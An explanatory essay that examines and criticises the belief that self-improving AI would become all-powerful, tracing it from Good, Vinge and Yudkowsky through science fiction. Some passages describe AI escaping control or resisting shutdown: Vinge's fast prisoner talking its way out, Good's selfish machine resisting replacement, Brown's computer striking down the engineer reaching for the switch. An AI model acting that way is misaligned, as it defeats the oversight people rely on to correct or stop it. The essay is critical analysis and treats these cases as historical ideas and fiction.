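# The belief that self-modifying AI would become all-powerful: where it came from, what is wrong with it and who holds it

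## What the belief says and the ideas it rests on

The omnipotence belief is the view that an artificial intelligence (AI) able to rewrite its own program would rapidly make itself so intelligent that it could do practically anything. The view has no established name, so this one is just a label. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, satirizes it with a story in which a computer that runs a paper clip factory "recursively self-improves to Godlike powers" and then starts filling the universe with paper clips. Many people hold something like this belief in earnest.

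Critics often attribute the belief to transhumanists, who think that people may and should use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities. A person can be a transhumanist without having any opinion about self-modifying AI. Only some transhumanists are singularitarians, people who expect a technological singularity (a break in history that greater-than-human intelligence would cause) and want to bring it about safely.

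AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, Fortune (2026) reported. AI agents also run experiments, though people still set the research priorities, according to the British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*. The dispute is therefore about how far and how fast this process will go, and what it will produce.

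### The vocabulary

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps produce better AI, which is then better at producing the next. Writers define it differently. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, so that people may still do nearly all of the work or none of it, and the gains may explode or quickly fizzle out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also defines it loosely, requiring only that AI speed up the development of future AI. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and its *When AI builds itself* adds, "We are not there yet." So people can agree on the facts about current AI research and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The broad sense is better for examining the belief that self-modifying AI would become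 all-powerful, because it leaves open how the process ends.

Self-modification might end in an intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 term for a rapid, self-feeding rise in machine intelligence far past the human level. The result would be a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made that word familiar, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all fields. An intellect could meet that definition without being all-knowing or all-powerful.

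A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within hours, days or weeks. Some writers call this a hard takeoff, as opposed to a soft one, and others say that the AI would "foom", a word that Der Spiegel (2026) traces to 2008. The omnipotence belief in its usual form includes a fast takeoff, so someone who expects superintelligence after decades of gradual progress does not hold that form of the belief.

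The idea of a program that edits its own mind draws heavily on the concept of a seed AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its dangers, coined the term for an initial program built to understand and improve its own design. The seed AI entry on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that might start with minimal intelligence and rewrite its source code, without human help, until it reasons at least as well as a person. According to the entry on recursive self-improvement on the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research, neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves because nobody designed them to do so.

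That remark matters because today's leading systems are neural networks. Their abilities lie mostly in billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts, and hardly at all in code that a program could read and improve. When such a system helps to improve AI, it typically works on the software, data and experiments that go into a successor, without changing itself. The phrase "an AI that rewrites itself" therefore fits a seed AI but only loosely describes what now happens in AI companies.

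### Five claims in one

The belief sounds like a single idea, but it takes five claims to get from a program that edits its code to a being that can do anything:

1. A program can rewrite itself to be better.
2. Each version is better at rewriting.
3. The gains accelerate without limit.
4. Intelligence has no ceiling that matters.
5. Enough intelligence can do anything.

Cegłowski illustrates all of these ideas with a story set over one weekend. Researchers have built a robot that tells jokes. While they are at home, it recompiles itself to be a little funnier and a little smarter, then works on the part of itself that does the optimising, and repeats this as fast as the hardware allows. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human ever. Everyone who hears it dies laughing, and it builds spaceships to look for other species to amuse. The story is a caricature, as Cegłowski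 says, but it shows how the belief persuades people. Each step seems to follow so naturally from the last that listeners do not stop to ask whether it does.

In fact a person can accept any one of the claims and reject the next.

Claim 2 does not follow automatically from claim 1. Software that changes itself is common, and much of it does not improve. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to avoid detection, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Other programs do get better. A genetic algorithm, for instance, generates many candidate solutions, keeps the most successful, varies them and repeats. But the selection procedure usually never changes, so the program uses the same optimiser in the thousandth round as in the first. Yampolskiy sees the same limitation in buying more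 memory for a system, which makes it run better but no better at improving itself.

Even if each version is better at rewriting than the last, the gains may shrink. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. (These figures are illustrative, not measured.) Each version does its rewriting a little faster than the one before, so claim 2 holds for a while, but the improvement still stops.

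John Storrs Hall, a researcher who has written on nanotechnology and AI, described the same gap in more general terms in *Self-improving AI* (2007). He argued that even if humans can eventually create an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind can therefore create another at the same level, it does not follow that either the humans or the machine can keep improving without bound. Hall thought that claim needed a separate argument. He found the case for open-ended self-improvement more convincing than the case against it, chiefly because the scientific community as a whole seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn.

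"Without limit" in claim 3 also has a stronger and a weaker reading. In the weaker sense, a quantity that doubles every year grows without limit, although it is finite on every date. The stronger sense applies to equations with a finite-time singularity, whose value goes to infinity at a definite date. Ord, who studies such equations as models of recursive self-improvement, is not sure that anyone working in the field believes infinity would actually be reached. The usual assumption is that the equation stops matching reality before then.

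The gap between claims 3 and 4 is harder to see, because the gains that accelerate need not be gains in intelligence. Several recent models track how efficiently AI uses computing power, and Ord points out that, strictly, they describe an "efficiency explosion". Hall likewise distinguished speed from the capacity to learn. A human-level AI running a thousand times faster than a person could read and fully understand an average book in a second, but might still be unable to learn anything that a patient human could not. In the extreme case, a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly could become a million times faster and still only draw against a careful child. A ceiling "that matters" is a level like this, beyond which further improvement no longer changes the result.

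Nobody knows where such a ceiling lies for intelligence in general, and popular statements of the belief tend to ignore the question. Daniel O'Connell, the co-founder of an AI testing firm, told Cybernews for *AI builds its own successors* that something able to make itself smarter quickly becomes "as smart as it possibly can be". Cegłowski thought that there was probably some natural limit, but that for all anyone could tell it might be twice the human level or sixty thousand times. O'Connell's statement would be true in either case, even though the resulting worlds would be very different.

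### An unbeatable player without a queen

Chess best illustrates the last step, from intelligence to the power to do anything. Chess engines have long been far stronger than any human. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing a series of games against one of them, Stockfish. Titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master and about 3550 for this version of Stockfish. From an equal start, the rating formula gives the amateur roughly one chance in 1.3 million. With Stockfish's queen off the board, titotal lost only one game in ten, by avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity until the engine had too few left to make threats.

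Stockfish was harder to beat with smaller handicaps. When it started without two bishops, the results were about even. When it started without a rook, titotal lost about twenty games before getting a draw and needed about thirty more to get a win.

An extra queen is not always enough to beat an engine. Several programmers, independently of the main project behind another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have trained versions of it to play with missing pieces, and these are much harder to beat. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human now needs to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title just below grandmaster, to break even in fast games in which Leela starts without its queen. In a public challenge in 2026, Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at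 the slower of the permitted speeds, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) names only one player who came out ahead, the elite grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, who won by 20 points to 14.

The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that AlphaZero, a chess engine from Google DeepMind, would play at a rating of only about 1500 without its queen, and concluded: "Superintelligence is not omnipotence." The results above suggest that this estimate is many hundreds of points too low for an engine with the right training, at least in fast chess. The conclusion still holds, because time to think helps the human a great deal. With a rook missing, Leela performed about 600 rating points worse in games with 90 minutes on the clock than in three-minute games. And no engine, however strong, can win with only a king, since a king on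 its own cannot give checkmate.

Chess shows that a player can be far better than every human and still lose from some positions. But it gives no idea how large a head start humanity would have over a superintelligence, or whether humanity would keep it. Titotal concedes that the real world has hidden information, new inventions and betrayals, all of which favour the cleverer side, and that resources can be divided far more unevenly than in a chess game where one side starts without its queen.

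### What "magical" could mean

Cegłowski, in his talk, compares the superintelligence in these scenarios to a genie from folklore, all-powerful and disastrously literal. Many people similarly complain that believers treat intelligence as magic. The complaint is ambiguous, because "magical" can mean at least three things: breaking the laws of physics, being incomprehensible to us, or being able to achieve any goal.

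A believer can accept that a superintelligence would obey the laws of physics, including thermodynamics and the ban on sending signals faster than light, and still think it would achieve any goal it had. In an interview with Russell Blackford, the science fiction writer Greg Egan ridiculed the prospect of an AI "so intelligent that it is effectively omnipotent", but he granted that it did not obviously violate the laws of physics or logic.

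Being all-powerful does not require being incomprehensible either, although the two ideas often appear together. Whether something is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it. A mobile phone would have baffled a learned person in 1600, but it is not all-powerful. A chess player with an extra queen may have no idea why the chess engine Leela made a particular move and still beat it. Conversely, an AI that controlled every army and power station on Earth would have immense power by means that anyone could understand.

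The belief does require that the AI could achieve any goal, or at least any goal that physics allows. This restriction is reasonable, since omnipotence would otherwise include breaking the laws of physics, but it weakens the claim less than it seems to. Physics allows many outcomes that no amount of intelligence can guarantee. For example, nothing in physics prevents Stockfish from winning a chess game that it starts without its queen, but it can win only if its opponent makes a mistake.

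## How the idea of runaway self-improvement arose

The first people to write about self-improving machines made only some of the five claims, usually with reservations. Later writers added claims about speed, dates and godlike power, and some of the boldest additions came from people summarizing someone else's work.

### Machines that exceed their makers

A factory machine is normally more complicated than anything it makes, but simple organisms have had far more complex descendants. In lectures in 1948 and 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether an artificial automaton could also produce something more complex than itself, and he worked out a design on paper. One part of the automaton builds whatever a coded description specifies, a second part copies the description, and a third makes the other two take turns. Given a description of itself, the automaton builds a duplicate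 and attaches a copy of the description. If the description also includes an extra device, the offspring has that device and is more complex than its parent. Von Neumann thought that automata below a certain level of complexity could make only simpler things, while those above it could make things at least as complex as themselves.

This answered one objection to the claim that a program can rewrite itself to be better (claim 1). But von Neumann's automaton does not search for improvements. They have to come from a person or a lucky copying error, so the design involves no intelligence.

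The word "singularity" also goes back to von Neumann. After von Neumann died, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) thought von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress rather than superhuman intelligence.

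Another common objection was that a machine can do only what its designer has put into it. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, answered it in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). He argued that solving a problem always amounts to selecting the right answer from many possible ones, and that a small selection can set off a much larger one. Someone who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit choice by picking Green. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the telephone directory, which is a choice of 15.6 bits. He concluded that a designer could build a machine more intelligent than the designer. His only basis for calculating how far this might go was an analogy with engines. A workman with a thousand horsepower has ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, so a thinker with an amplifier of the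 same ratio would have "an I.Q of a million". Ashby's amplifier does not improve itself.

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that they would at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Turing was thinking of machines that learned and improved by experience. His wartime colleague I. J. Good added the idea of a feedback loop, in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones in turn.

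### Good's argument

Good developed his argument in stages. In a 1951 book review, he guessed that a machine would go from being inferior to a man to being superior once it "could do its own programming". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He predicted that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and thought that this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

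Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the path in more detail. He thought the main difficulty would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and offered the date "for what it is worth".

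In this account, the machine normally designs a successor rather than rewriting itself. Good considered self-modification only because a selfish machine might not want a better one to replace it. He suggested that people could then let it improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

His vocabulary was also milder than it sounds today. A footnote explains that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. When he called it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, he was discussing a low ceiling, where machines might be immensely useful for retrieving information, translating and writing music but remain uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. His remark looks like claim 4, but machines could pass that ceiling and still meet a higher one.

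The famous version came in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
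5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 nearly follows from the first two. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a machine far better than people at design should be able to improve on their work. But Good compared the machine with any one person, while a large organization would probably have built it. A machine could outdo every engineer individually and still achieve less than an entire industry, at least until it had many copies.

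Step 4 has a larger gap. For an explosion, the second machine must also be able to design a better third one, and so on, without the improvements becoming too small or too slow. Good gave no reason to expect this and wrote only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers states the missing assumption in *The Singularity*: "each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn". This is a form of claim 2, that each version is better at rewriting, and it might be false. Even if it is true, the gains may run out, as they do for Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code.

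Good therefore asserted claims 1 and 2 as claims about successors, and a weak form of claim 3 in which gains are rapid but not described as infinite. The five steps concern only thinking, particularly designing, and include neither unlimited intelligence nor the power to do anything.

Good used godlike language in his papers, but as a joke. In both 1962 and 1965 he called the machine a deus ex machina, after the god whom ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to sort out the plot. In the 1962 paper he wrote that the machines would make sensible political and economic suggestions, and that people would follow them because the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. An editor added a note that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would take a very long time to make progress on them.

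Later writers often treated the 1965 passage as stronger than it is. James Barrat called it a "simple and elegant proof" in a book extract published on Gizmodo. Writers also often leave out the proviso about docility. The quotation in organism.earth's collection of Good's sayings ends just before it. Good later grew more worried. His paper opened by saying that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but in autobiographical notes from 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

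### Adding speed and dates

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closest to the modern image of a program that works on itself. In September 1966, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he wrote that such a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognize an improvement. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have both. The programs of the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. But he wrote that once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin, and he was unsure whether people could keep control of the result.

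Minsky's conditions are more useful than Good's definition because people can check whether a given program meets them. Minsky did not say how fast the process would be, but the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke did, in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968). Clarke expected a "chain reaction" once machines passed the borders of intelligence. The explosion would come after very few computer generations, each of which might last only a few months.

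Clarke also presented a bolder version of Good's ideas to Playboy's readers. According to Clarke, Good believed that machines more intelligent than people "can answer all our questions and solve all our problems". In 1959 Good had written that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and in 1962 that the machines could tackle the most difficult ones, which does not mean they would solve them. Clarke turned a prediction about who would do the work into something close to claim 5, that enough intelligence can do anything. He also quoted the line about the last invention without its proviso.

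Two years later the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) attributed a much more dramatic forecast to Minsky. It said that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine would then educate itself at fantastic speed, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him. Accurate or not, the article presented most of the omnipotence belief as a leading scientist's view to readers of *Life*, a magazine with millions of subscribers.

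Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 meeting that launched AI as a field, listed a series of milestones for AI in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). They included a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement, a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics, and finally AI with many times the capacity of all the world's computer scientists. In his model, artificial scientists make computers cheaper, which pays for more artificial scientists. On his cost estimates, growth reaches an "infinity point" in about 2036.

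Good had guessed when the machine would arrive, whereas Solomonoff's equations gave a date when progress itself would become infinite. Solomonoff did not believe this would happen. He wrote that such results in science usually mean the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches, and his own equations assumed that technologies nobody had yet discovered would keep halving computing costs. His more modest estimate was a scientific community about a hundred times as large as the existing one. This would still affect society enormously, as if people had received relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers all in one year.

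Solomonoff thought these machines could predict the results of social policies much better than people can, but that finite computing power, imperfect models and quantum mechanics would still limit them. A public forecast can also turn out false because people change their behaviour in response to it. He made claim 2 and a restrained version of claim 3, and his remarks on prediction count against claim 5.

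The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted when computers would match the human brain without assuming that they would improve themselves. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he plotted how much computing power a given sum had bought over the twentieth century, estimated the power of the brain and extended the trend to that level. He estimated that a 10-million-dollar supercomputer would reach it before 2010 and a 1,000-dollar personal computer by 2030. Moravec expected intelligent robots to become humanity's descendants and eventually surpass it. That conclusion requires only that hardware keep improving steadily and that software keep pace. Writers who believed in runaway self-improvement nevertheless took a starting date for it from his figures.

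### Vinge's runaway

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast based largely on the trend in computer hardware. He listed four ways it might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. The last two start with people, and Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI from nothing.

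Vinge argued that the new minds, however they were created, would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds on a still shorter timescale. This combines claims 2 and 3. He described the result in stronger language than his predecessors, as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" that might happen "in the blink of an eye". He wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the breakthrough, and mentioned a story by Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. He did not calculate the speed. He defined the singularity as a point where people must discard their models of the world because a new reality has taken over, not as an infinity in an equation. This definition describes a limit on what people can predict and does not by itself establish how powerful the new minds will be.

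Vinge argued that superhuman machines would be hard to contain. He thought Good had seen the essence of the runaway but had not followed up its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge called a mind that is human but fast "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would also be different in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never produce a human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

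Unlike Good's five steps, the prison example is a real argument about power. It supports the modest conclusion that a clever prisoner can often get past slow guards it can talk to, but escaping from a house is far from being able to do anything.

Gods first appear in earnest in Vinge's essay, though in a limited role. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. The universe would then be full of "benevolent gods". He presented this as a wonderful dream but did not expect it to come true, because rules strict enough to make such a being safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted competitors. Near the end he quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who defined God as what mind becomes once it has passed beyond human comprehension, a definition that does not require a god to be all-powerful.

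He also explained how the prediction might fail. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could have ten orders of magnitude less computing power than the brain. Engineers might then be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving people with very powerful machines that never "wake up".

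### Yudkowsky and the Powers

Vinge's essay found an enthusiastic audience on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a seventeen-year-old member, wrote to the list on November 16, 1996, about the "Powers", Vinge's name for godlike minds in one of his novels (Yudkowsky, 1996). The Powers would be smarter than people and think faster, and Yudkowsky could not imagine them reaching an intermediate level and stopping. A smarter being, he wrote, is better at inventing still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity."

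Yudkowsky calculated that computer power would become infinite four years after machines matched human researchers. He started from the premise that computer power doubles every two years, and reasoned that once the researchers are themselves computer programs, it doubles every two years of their time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). Yudkowsky presented this infinity as the answer, whereas Solomonoff had treated a similar one as a warning about his own equations.

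Other transhumanists on the list raised serious objections to the strongest form of claim 3 within two days. The economist Robin Hanson had already pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that faster computers would be enough, however the difficulty grew. Hanson (1996) answered the next day that "computer power does not equal smartness", and that nobody had shown why a doubling should take two subjective years. If progress depends partly on building factories or waiting for experiments, for example, thinking faster shortens only part of the work. Leitl (1996) disputed even the first premise, arguing that computers were already approaching saturation and that memory speed was hardly rising.

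On November 18, 1996, Yudkowsky announced an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", meant to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" (Yudkowsky, 1996). He held that discussing life after the singularity was futile and that the interim meaning of life was to get there as fast as possible. The Extropians continued to argue about this, and in September 1998 they spent two weeks discussing Vinge's idea with Vinge himself. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) begins with the question of whether posthumans would be understandable. Yudkowsky did speculate about the posthuman world that year, but in *Singularity Analysis* he called this "a series of educated guesses" (Yudkowsky, 1998).

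Yudkowsky kept revising the essay for years. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) still opened with the question of what happens when AIs do the research that makes computers faster, but the calculation now included a date, 2021, for hardware equal to the human brain. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would also be able to reprogram itself to be smarter as well as faster. He hoped this would end disease, ageing and hunger, and give every human being a life of endless growth.

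Meanwhile Yudkowsky had begun trying to bring the singularity about. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set out the technologies and resources this would require and proposed an institution to organize the work. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. In 2001 he wrote two long documents for it, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* and *Creating Friendly AI*, which moved the feedback from hardware to software. Human programmers would do most of the work on a seed AI at first, and the program would take over more of it as its abilities grew.

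These documents popularized the distinction between a hard and a soft takeoff. *Creating Friendly AI* treated a hard takeoff partly as a safety assumption, because designers could not rule one out and so should make sure that the AI would remain benevolent if it happened. That is a weaker position than predicting a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky also described what might come afterwards. In his "Sysop Scenario", a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology would act as an operating system for all the matter in human-inhabited space and would stop people from harming one another. He offered this as one possible future among several, but it was still far closer to claim 5 than anything in Good's papers. By 2001 he had put forward some version of all five claims.

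On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", including the essay, the plan and both seed AI documents. He also came to distinguish three schools of thought about the singularity. The first predicts accelerating technological change from trends such as the growth of computer power. The second, which he associates with Vinge, holds that people cannot foresee what greater-than-human minds will do. The third is Good's feedback argument. Yudkowsky complained about people who mix the three together, although he had done so himself in his messages of 1996. He now relies on the feedback argument and no longer on the steady doubling of computer speed.

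His view of goals also changed. As a teenager he had wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible because he trusted smarter minds to work out what was worth doing. He came to believe that a self-improving mind would tend to keep the goals it started with, so the first one might determine the future of intelligent life from Earth. This made him much more pessimistic, but he still expected such a mind to be enormously powerful.

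Yudkowsky was more cautious about the explosion itself. Good had written that it would "unquestionably" happen, but *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asks how much intelligence a mind gains when it invests its intelligence in improving itself. Yudkowsky thought the returns would probably be large but called the study of them an open problem. In July 2023 the programmer George Hotz included the essay with the four-year calculation among five links that had shaped how he thinks.

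## How superintelligence came to be imagined as all-powerful

Good's ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, but nothing in his argument implied that it could move physical objects. Fiction writers had been giving thinking machines far greater powers since at least 1932. In their stories, the powers usually come from physics that the author invented because the plot needed it. Later popular writers kept the powers but explained much less about where they came from.

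### Where fictional machines get their power

John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) already contains something like an intelligence explosion. In the year 2538, machines do all the work and most of the two million people alive spend their time playing games. When alien ships attack, the machines spend a day building F-1, a new kind of brain that combines the knowledge of the existing science machines. F-1 builds F-2, which immediately starts making others. About a day later, F-2 creates a sphere of "pure force" that turns the aliens' flagship inside out without damaging it and sends the whole fleet home.

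For much of the story, however, the cleverer side loses. The aliens have almost no intelligent machines, and Earth's machines have just learned to tap the "Ultimate Energy", the complete annihilation of matter, more efficiently than the aliens do. Earth's machines still lose the main battle because the aliens put up a shield that the machines do not understand. F-2 works out how to make the shield too late to protect more than two people. The sphere wins because it draws its energy from the fabric of space. The Ultimate Energy is also partly a human achievement, since F-1 discovers it by completing a guess about hydrogen atoms made by a man called Roal.

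Other writers had imagined evolving machines before Campbell. The book chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* discusses his story alongside S. Fowler Wright's gloomier *Automata* (1929). But Campbell's machines are closer to the later idea of self-modifying AI because they design their successors deliberately and very fast.

In Fredric Brown's story *Answer* (1954), an engineer solders the last connection between the computers of ninety-six billion planets, and somebody asks the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God." When the engineer jumps for the switch, lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. Nobody has given the computer any means of making lightning, and Brown does not explain how it does so. People make all the improvements to the computer, which never modifies itself, but the story still relies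 on claim 5, that enough knowledge gathered in one place turns into power.

Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question*, published two years later, does have computers that design their own successors. Each takes a million years or more, mostly to collect data. People keep asking these computers how to reverse entropy, the running down of the universe as its energy becomes unusable. For ten trillion years the computers reply that there is insufficient data for a meaningful answer. Thinking harder does not help, and the last computer finds the answer only after it has collected all the data there is. It then restarts the universe with the words "Let there be light!"

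Asimov's device is hyperspace. The computer has moved there and consists of neither matter nor energy, so it outlasts the stars. Asimov also assumes that entropy can be reversed, though there is no reason in physics to expect this on the scale of a universe. One of the computers says that no problem is insoluble in all conceivable circumstances, which is close to claim 5. This is true in the story because Asimov wrote the ending that way.

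Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by about 2030, which made it hard to write about ordinary people having adventures in spaceships thousands of years from now. According to *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on one of his later novels, he had to think hard about how to keep the singularity from happening in his fiction. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he prevented it by making the laws of physics vary across the galaxy.

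John Clute's *Introduction* to the novel (2020) describes the four zones. Near the galaxy's centre, almost no thought is possible. The next zone out is the Slow Zone, where humans evolved, nothing travels faster than light and conscious AI is very unlikely. The Beyond, farther out, allows both faster-than-light travel and conscious AI. Only the outermost region, the Transcend, can contain gods, "or creatures we easily confuse with gods", in Clute's words. The novel's heroes kill a malevolent god by changing the physics around it, extending the Slow Zone until it covers their enemy. Vinge told Norwescon, a science fiction convention, that the zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". In 1996 Yudkowsky borrowed the novel's word "Powers" for the minds he expected to follow the singularity. He expected them on Earth, which in Vinge's galaxy lies in the Slow Zone, where they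 could not exist.

### A machine that controls matter first

The fullest portrayal of an all-powerful AI is Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel written in 1994 and published online in 2002. A programmer, Lawrence, builds a computer from chips that communicate faster than light through a newly discovered "Correlation Effect". When the company threatens to close the project, the computer, Prime Intellect, tries to find a practical use for the effect. It has between six and ten theories of how the effect works but cannot tell which is right, so it asks Lawrence for the laboratory's test data. With the data, it produces a new physics in less than a minute.

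It then runs experiments. It makes a faint patch of infrared light, uses the result to correct its estimate of a natural constant, and moves a briefcase into the air but forgets to hold it up. Soon it teleports a government adviser out of the room and removes tumours from a dying woman in a nearby hospital.

Prime Intellect improves itself only at this point, because looking after the woman takes up its attention and it needs more capacity. It copies its circuits into some spare silicon crystals, and about twenty minutes later it has a block nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. The new block would melt in a fraction of a second if the Correlation Effect did not carry away the heat, in defiance of thermodynamics. In the usual version of the omnipotence belief, a machine gains control of matter by making itself more intelligent, but Williams has Prime Intellect control matter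 first and use that control to improve itself.

In *Technical Background*, a note on the novel, Williams writes that he knew he would have to assume a universe that permits such powers, so he made the universe itself a big computer, which a clever enough machine could hack. The speed of the takeoff was also a storytelling decision. His first outline, in 1982, allowed a couple of thousand years to get from faster-than-light signals to such powers. In 1994 he "compressed things a bit", and in the novel people have had the signals for only a few years when Prime Intellect makes the final breakthrough.

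Williams does not expect anything similar to happen in reality. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he writes that an AI might well exploit ways of acting on the world that people have missed, but "we can't expect it to exploit modalities which don't exist". He thinks a real singularity would probably level off closer to the one in his short story *Passages in the Void*. The machines in that story are completely friendly, but their knowledge and control are limited, and one of their mistakes leads to humanity's extinction.

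Some fictional machines are dangerous without any new physics. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government has already put the computer in charge of the nuclear arsenal. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* (about 2014), which attacks the idea of the singularity, complains that such stories skip the moment when the machine becomes intelligent. In *The Terminator*, for example, the military system Skynet simply "got smart". The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam told the magazine that nobody who has written real code expects a program to work perfectly at the first attempt and start "bootstrapping itself to godhood".

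The article's confident claim that AI was not moving towards general ability now looks wrong, but its complaint about missing steps is still fair and applies to power as well as intelligence. Machine gods have become so common in fiction that TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, has a stock heading for them, "Deus est Machina", and its entry on *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* lists Prime Intellect under it. Readers who know the type no longer need an explanation of how the machine does what it does.

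### How a remark about magic became a promise

Arthur C. Clarke's third law is "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clarke's Laws* traces it to a letter that *Science* printed in January 1968 under the heading "Clarke's Third Law on UFO's". Clarke added it to *Profiles of the Future* in 1973, in a footnote that Why Evolution Is True's *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (2014) reproduces. The University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* notes that the idea is older than his wording.

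Arthur C. Clarke's law that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic" describes how a technology looks to someone who doesn't understand it. The engineer who built it may find it quite ordinary. People often read the law in reverse, as though a sufficiently advanced technology could do anything we would call magic, but this does not follow. A well-read person in 1850 might have found a video call and a time machine equally magical, and only the video call has turned out to be possible.

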